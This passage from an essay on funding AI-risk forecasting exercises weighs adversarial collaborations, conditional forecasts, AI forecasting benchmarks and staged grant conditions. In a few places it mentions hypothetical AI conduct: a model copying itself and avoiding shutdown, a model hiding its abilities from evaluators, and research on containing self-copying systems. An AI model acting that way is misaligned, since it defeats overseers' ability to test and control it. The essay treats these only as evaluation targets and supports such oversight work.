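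Workspace theorists replied in *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* that several of the results confirm the theory. They also objected that the study couldn't test the theory's most central predictions, which are about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, because participants could see every picture clearly. That may be true, but workspace theorists had helped develop the design, and the researchers had used clear pictures partly so that nobody could blame a failed prediction on a weak signal.

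Other adversarial collaborations have ended in much the same way. None of the 29 scholars surveyed by Isch and colleagues said that the results had favored their opponents, and five complained that their opponents hadn't changed their views enough. Isch and colleagues don't know of any such project in which one side openly admitted a thorough defeat. People whose theories did well may have been more willing to answer the survey, but it would have to have missed many people whose theories did badly for the overall pattern to change.

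Stubbornness is only part of the explanation. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, point out that rival theories often make the same predictions, so an experiment can count against several theories without showing which is best. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from another adversarial collaboration on consciousness, describes a related problem. When every theory has to make a prediction about the same experiment, researchers may settle on a test that isn't central to any of them. Some theorists then need extra assumptions to make a prediction, and have little confidence in it.

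AI tests can fail in the same ways. Each side could give up a claim about what AI can do and keep the belief that matters more to them. If evaluators show that a model can copy itself and avoid shutdown, someone who is skeptical because killing every human would be difficult could accept the result and remain almost as skeptical. If the evaluators find nothing, a concerned researcher could say that a clever model would have hidden its abilities.

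A funder who switches from exercises to experiments in the hope of agreement will probably be disappointed again. But experiments can be useful without agreement. A company deciding which safeguards to put on a model needs to know whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon, so the test is worth running even if no skeptic reads the results. A list of cruxes has no comparable second use. This is the best reason to prefer evaluations over exercises when a funder can afford only one.

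### Agreeing beforehand how to read a result

The consciousness project also shows how an agreement between opponents can improve an evaluation. Integrated information theorists counted among their successes the finding that the back of the brain gave the clearest information about what people were seeing. But the two sides had agreed beforehand that this prediction wasn't critical to the theory and that the one about synchronization, which failed, was. Readers can therefore give the success less weight than the theory's supporters would like.

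The agreement also made some of the excuses testable. If the synchronization was missing because there were too few electrodes, it should appear when researchers record from more of the right places. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests planned in monkeys and mice, and its authors include proponents of both theories. The written plan also protected the theorists. Proponents of integrated information theory could point out that the final analysis used a looser rule for choosing electrodes than the plan had specified, and nobody could have checked that complaint without the plan.

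FRI's conditional forecasts can do some of this for AI. For example, Ume expected to become much less worried after a METR finding, because a truly dangerous AI would have hidden its abilities. If a worried researcher gave that reason only after such a finding, it would sound like an excuse. Ume gave it years in advance, so it counts as a prediction, and Ume would have to explain why if the finding came and the worry didn't decrease.

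For most AI evidence, nobody has recorded in advance how much it should change people's forecasts. When two OpenAI models broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, nobody could say how much the 22 participants ought to change theirs, because FRI had never asked them about that test. Both camps could therefore decide what the result meant after they knew it.

Adding this step to an evaluation would cost little. If 22 people each spent 10 hours on it at $100 an hour, and staff cost another $28,000, the total would be $50,000, or 5% of a $1 million evaluation grant. Before the evaluation began, participants would say what they expected it to find, how each possible result would change their estimates, and which flaws in the test would lead them to ignore the result. The evaluators could then fix some of those flaws before starting. For example, a test that left the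 model to act unprompted might have dealt with Blake's doubts about the METR question.

Rosenberg thinks forecasts are most useful alongside detailed reports on the same subject, ideally by several experts who disagree, but he says such reports often don't exist. A funder could commission the report, the forecasts and the test together.

The main danger is delay. ARC-COGITATE, the consortium that ran the consciousness project, dates its first meeting to March 2018, seven years before the *Nature* paper came out. The pandemic caused part of the delay, but adversarial projects are slow anyway. Scholars told Isch and colleagues that they had argued at length over methods. Some thought this saved trouble later because, as one put it, "We had to all agree up front what a good project looked like."

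AI evaluators can't wait seven years, or even one, for a test design, because by then companies will have replaced the model to be tested. It would be quicker for evaluators to design the test themselves, give both camps a week or two to object, and record in advance how each person will interpret the results. Some people will still explain away a result they don't like, but anyone can compare their explanation with their recorded interpretation.

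## Setting the terms of a further grant

### The decision and who makes it

A grant for another exercise should start from a decision that someone at the foundation has to make by a certain date, because a goal like "understand AI risk better" is too vague. For example, the director of an AI program might have to decide whether to spend $20 million in January 2028 on research into containing AI systems that try to copy themselves. Before anyone recruits participants, the director should write down which forecasts would change that decision, and in which direction.

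A commenter on Abramovitch's post who founded two forecasting companies argues that almost nobody pays to find out how forecasts can get into decisions. Over 20 years, the companies have worked with more than 150 businesses, government agencies and think tanks. According to the founder, clients canceled because too few employees took part or because managers ignored the forecasts, never because the forecasts were too inaccurate. Managers ignored even accurate forecasts about product demand, launch dates and budget overruns, because acting on them would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control. The founder thinks grantmakers have kept paying for accuracy, platforms, benchmarks and tournaments because such work is easy to measure.

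The founder's team now works on that problem, so the founder has a stake in calling it the important one. Departing clients may also have been too polite to complain about accuracy. An active forecaster who studied the same question came to nearly the opposite view, that some effective altruist organizations were eager for forecasts but didn't get any good enough to use. In a tournament on AI progress that Open Philanthropy ran with Metaculus, each question drew about 25 to 35 forecasters, who left few comments and mostly extended trend lines.

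Naming the decision first helps with both problems, because the question writers then know what to ask and the director has promised to use the answers. The director should also help choose the questions. In the founder's experience, senior people dismiss a 63% forecast on its own but pay attention to it when it is part of an account of a few plausible futures. Nobody has tested this in a controlled trial, but helping to choose the questions would take the director only a few hours.

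The director could promise to spend the $20 million on the research if both camps expect it to cut the chance of an uncontrolled escape by at least a quarter, and to decline if both expect a cut of less than a tenth. Otherwise, the director would first spend $2 million on tests that might show which camp is right. This rule gives the funder a reason to invite both camps, because either camp's forecast could change the decision. If the director would follow one camp regardless of the other, an ordinary expert panel would be cheaper.

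### Who takes part

In 2023, Open Philanthropy paid for the exercise, and its staff suggested people for the concerned side. There is no evidence that this biased the forecasts. But people a funder's staff recommend are likely to share the staff's views on AI, and some may depend on the funder for grants. A funder that asks these people what they think will partly hear its own opinions repeated. The arrangement also gives skeptics an easy reason to dismiss the result.

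FRI also had to guess what the concerned group would forecast, and at least one member initially forecast 4%, below the 10% FRI had in mind.

A better method would be an open call in which every applicant submits a forecast, a page of reasons and a list of their funders. Each camp would read the other's pages with the names removed and rate which applicants seem most worth arguing with. Someone with no stake in the result would draw the participants by lot from the highest-rated applicants. The funder's staff could send the call to people they admire but would have no say in who is chosen. Highly rated applicants who were not drawn could forecast at the start and end without joining the discussions, as the comparison group that the 2023 project lacked. This method is untested for AI risk, but it would add little to the cost.

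The same care should go into choosing judges. In 2023, FRI named a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers to decide whether an AI had solved a famous math problem. Both camps should accept the judges in advance, because neither has much trust in the other's authorities. Of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven would keep the same risk estimate whether or not those researchers halved theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that a question makes a poor crux if its answer depends on people who clearly belong to one "team."

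Rosenberg plans to recruit more experts who expect AI to transform the world soon. This would fill another gap, since the sample has too few of them to compare their school of thought with another. But because they would be recruited for their view, their share of the sample can't show how common that view is. FRI should report their forecasts separately and leave them out of any figure for what "experts" think.

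FRI is using its monthly panel to identify the best forecasters of AI. Once FRI has a list, a funder could ask it to include some of them in each camp. The contract should also require the same hours from both sides, because the median skeptic in 2023 worked more than twice as long as the median concerned participant.

### Which format to pay for

FRI's ideas for a new format are mostly untested.

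| Change | What FRI has tried so far |
|---|---|
| Fewer, better-matched pairs | Calls between pairs every two weeks in 2023, with no comparison of ways to match people |
| Meetings in person | None; the 2023 participants used a forum and video calls |
| Researchers to help each side | Reading and three question sessions for the skeptics in 2023, but no research teams |
| Written reports beside the numbers | One case, on AI and biological weapons |
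| Questions about joint outcomes | One small survey of seven forecasters |

How FRI pairs skeptics with concerned participants could matter a lot, because the same evidence affects people so differently. Suppose METR found that a model had dangerous abilities. This would bring a pair closer if it alarmed the skeptic and reassured the concerned participant, who might think it left time to stop the model. The opposite reactions would move them further apart. FRI has each person's answers from 2023, so it could pair people who expect to learn from the same test. A funder should then treat any agreement as applying only to those pairs, because FRI would have picked them for being able to agree.

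Some evidence supports having participants work together. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites randomized trials in which teams of forecasters were more accurate than individuals. But those trials dealt with short-term questions and didn't set skeptics against concerned experts. They also don't show that meeting in person is better than a video call. With six pairs, only an enormous difference between the two would be detectable, so a funder should pay for travel only if the participants want it.

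Written reports are a safer thing for funders to pay for. Luca Righetti, a senior adviser to FRI, wrote a detailed analysis of how AI might help people make biological weapons. It complements a survey of experts on the same subject, which he co-authored. A reader who doubts the survey's numbers can turn to the analysis and look for the step in its argument that seems wrong. For the example grant, two experts who disagree could each write a report on whether containment research would work.

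Questions about joint outcomes would reveal disagreements that separate forecasts miss. In 2023, the median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median skeptic gave 2%, and the two camps' ranges didn't overlap. Yet members of each camp disagreed about whether such growth would be a good sign. Two people could both put the chance of such growth at 40% and the chance of catastrophe at 20%, but disagree about how likely the two are to happen together.

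| Outcome | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and catastrophe | 4% | 12% |
| Growth, no catastrophe | 36% | 28% |
| Catastrophe, no growth | 16% | 8% |
| Neither | 44% | 52% |

The first person puts the risk at 10% if the growth happens and 27% if it doesn't. The second puts it at 30% and 13%. They would give identical answers to the two separate questions, but seeing the growth happen would lower the first person's estimate of the risk and raise the second's.

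The drawback is that each added event doubles the number of combinations. Two events produce four combinations and ten produce 1,024, far more than anyone will work through.

### What AI can do more cheaply

An AI could work through all 1,024 combinations, and Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper. How much a funder can save depends on how good the forecasts are and which parts of an exercise consist of forecasting.

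AI now forecasts ordinary short-term questions about as well as the best people. ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), compares AI systems with 39 superforecasters who answered a set of questions in July 2024. FRI's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026. In July, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from them. The best one, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which no AI had done before.

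Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and answered two years ago, while the AI systems kept improving. FRI acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

Metaculus avoids this problem by using fresh human forecasts, and its results support the same conclusion. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

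However, AI systems may do worse on the questions a funder would ask in one of these exercises, because a newly written crux about AI risk has no market price. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price for each market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analyzed 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market and none demonstrably beat it. FRI's baseline models scored 68.1 on its index with the price but only 51.5 without it, barely better than the 50 they would get by answering 50% every time. The best systems may do better than this without a price, since they have search tools and other help that the baseline models lack.

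Cruxes also need conditional forecasts. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when FRI tested AI systems on these about a year ago, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to think AI still trails top superforecasters at conditional forecasting, and they expect a better measurement within months. FRI is also using the strategy game Freeciv to study whether AI can identify cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with an AI law.

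Forecasters also struggle to predict AI progress. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated its speed every year. For example, he says that in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

A funder can use AI to draft and screen questions, catch inconsistent answers and supply a baseline for short-term forecasts, but AI can't replace the participants. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes a psychology project that used AI to assist its participants.

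Cutting the price of forecasts a hundredfold would save less than it might seem. Alexander says a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so a hundredth of that price would be tens of dollars per job. But in the rough estimate of $420,000 for repeating the 2023 project, participants' time accounts for only $122,000. Even if their forecasts were free, the total would fall by less than a third. Most of the money goes to staff, so AI will save more if it can do much of their drafting and sorting.

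### Mapping the arguments from transcripts

Software can also help find out what each side believes. *Why They Disagree* uses three language models to map the debate from podcast interviews. Two separately list the premises behind each conclusion, and the third combines their lists. The models label every premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, or a value judgment. They then compare optimists with pessimists and look for the premises underlying each disagreement.

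The models examined 9,182 pairs of opposing arguments about extinction and found a direct contradiction in 82% of them. About 40% of the root disagreements were about cause and effect, and 26% were about forecasts. Only 19% were about current facts, half the share the researchers would have expected from how often speakers cited facts, and 11% were about values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

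The software seems to read the arguments accurately. Two human reviewers checked 200 of them, and neither had any reservation about 196. But 76% of the conclusions in the full collection depended on at least one unstated premise that the models had to infer. The podcast's host also chose the speakers, and they couldn't correct the map.

This method could replace much of an exercise's early work. In 2023, participants and staff spent weeks producing about 250 ideas for cruxes. A new project could start from the map, ask participants to correct its errors, and use the rest of their paid time for forecasts.

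### Paying in stages

With these savings, the example grant could cost about $250,000, in three payments.

| Payment | What it buys | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Ten questions, with forecasts from six people in each camp | $60,000 |
| July 2027 | Paired discussions, two written reports and a comparison group | $165,000 |
| February 2028 | A check on what the director did, and scoring in 2028 and 2030 | $25,000 |

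These figures assume that participants earn $100 an hour and that a year of staff time costs $150,000. Each of the 12 participants works for eight hours in the first stage and 40 in the second. Staff work for four months in the first stage, five in the second and two in the third. Each report costs $25,000, and 12 people in the comparison group work for four hours each.

The funder releases the second payment only if the project meets three conditions by June 30, 2027:

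- At least three of the ten questions will have answers before January 2028, and the director has written down how each answer would move at least $2 million.
- Where a question needs new research, someone has agreed to pay for it.
- Participants answer the conditional questions again three weeks later without seeing their first answers, and the typical answer neither doubles nor halves.

The last condition guards against forecasts that people make up on the spot. The 2023 question about two escalating AI disasters would not have met it, because the concerned group's median conditional forecast fell from 37% to 17% after its members thought about it more.

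The conditions deliberately do not include agreement between the camps, because a funder who counted how many participants changed their minds could easily end a good project or renew a bad one by luck. About 34% of the scholars surveyed by Isch and colleagues reported some change in beliefs. If each of 12 participants had a 34% chance of changing their mind, about four would do so on average, but two or fewer would about one time in six.

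The conditions should also use measures that won't shift for unrelated reasons. Dominus found that the superforecasters' published score on ForecastBench fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, though they had forecast only once, in 2024. The score depends partly on the difficulty of the whole pool of questions, which had increased. If a grant condition were tied to that score, the grantee could meet or miss it regardless of its own work.

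If the project misses any condition, the funder publishes the questions and pays nothing more. The funder allows only one extension, of up to a month. If the project meets every condition but the forecasts don't affect the January decision, the funder pays for the final check and scoring but doesn't fund another exercise of this kind until the 2030 results are in.

A staged grant limits the loss from a failed project to $60,000. If the project has an even chance of passing, the funder would spend $155,000 on average. Suppose the better use of the $20 million would do 20% more good than the worse one, a difference worth $4 million. The full exercise would then pay for itself if it made the director about 6 percentage points more likely to choose the better use.

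Working this way adds decisions, which take staff time that large AI funders are short of, so an outside judge whom both camps accept should apply the test and release the money. A new organization might also struggle to hire people with only four months of funding promised, but FRI already has general funding until 2028 and has taken on small projects before. Open Philanthropy once gave it $100,000 to work on a forecasting benchmark, through the call for proposals that FRI's tournament had partly inspired.

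### Signs of failure

A list of cruxes that nobody will pay to resolve is a bad sign. Participants may agree that a test would be informative while every evaluator considers it too expensive or too dangerous. The funder should ask evaluators about this in the first stage and drop any question that needs a test no one will run. If the director would also refuse to pay for the test, the question probably matters less to the decision than it seemed.

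Funders should also worry if people cite the forecasts but don't use them. Press mentions and invited talks in a final report show only that people noticed the forecasts. The judge should ask the director which grants grew, shrank or disappeared because of them, and compare the answer with what the director wrote down beforehand.

The third sign is a goal that changes after the results arrive. A grantee who promised to inform the $20 million decision might later claim that the project built trust between the camps or improved the public debate. These benefits can be valuable, but a grantee who wants money for them should apply again and name them as the goal, so that the funder can compare the project with other ways to achieve them.

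Funders can also change the criteria they set in advance. A director who planned to turn down the containment research if both camps expected little from it may find a reason to fund it anyway. Sometimes the reason will be good, because a lot can happen in AI in ten months. The director should write down the reason before making the grant and give it to the judge, who can publish it with the forecasts.
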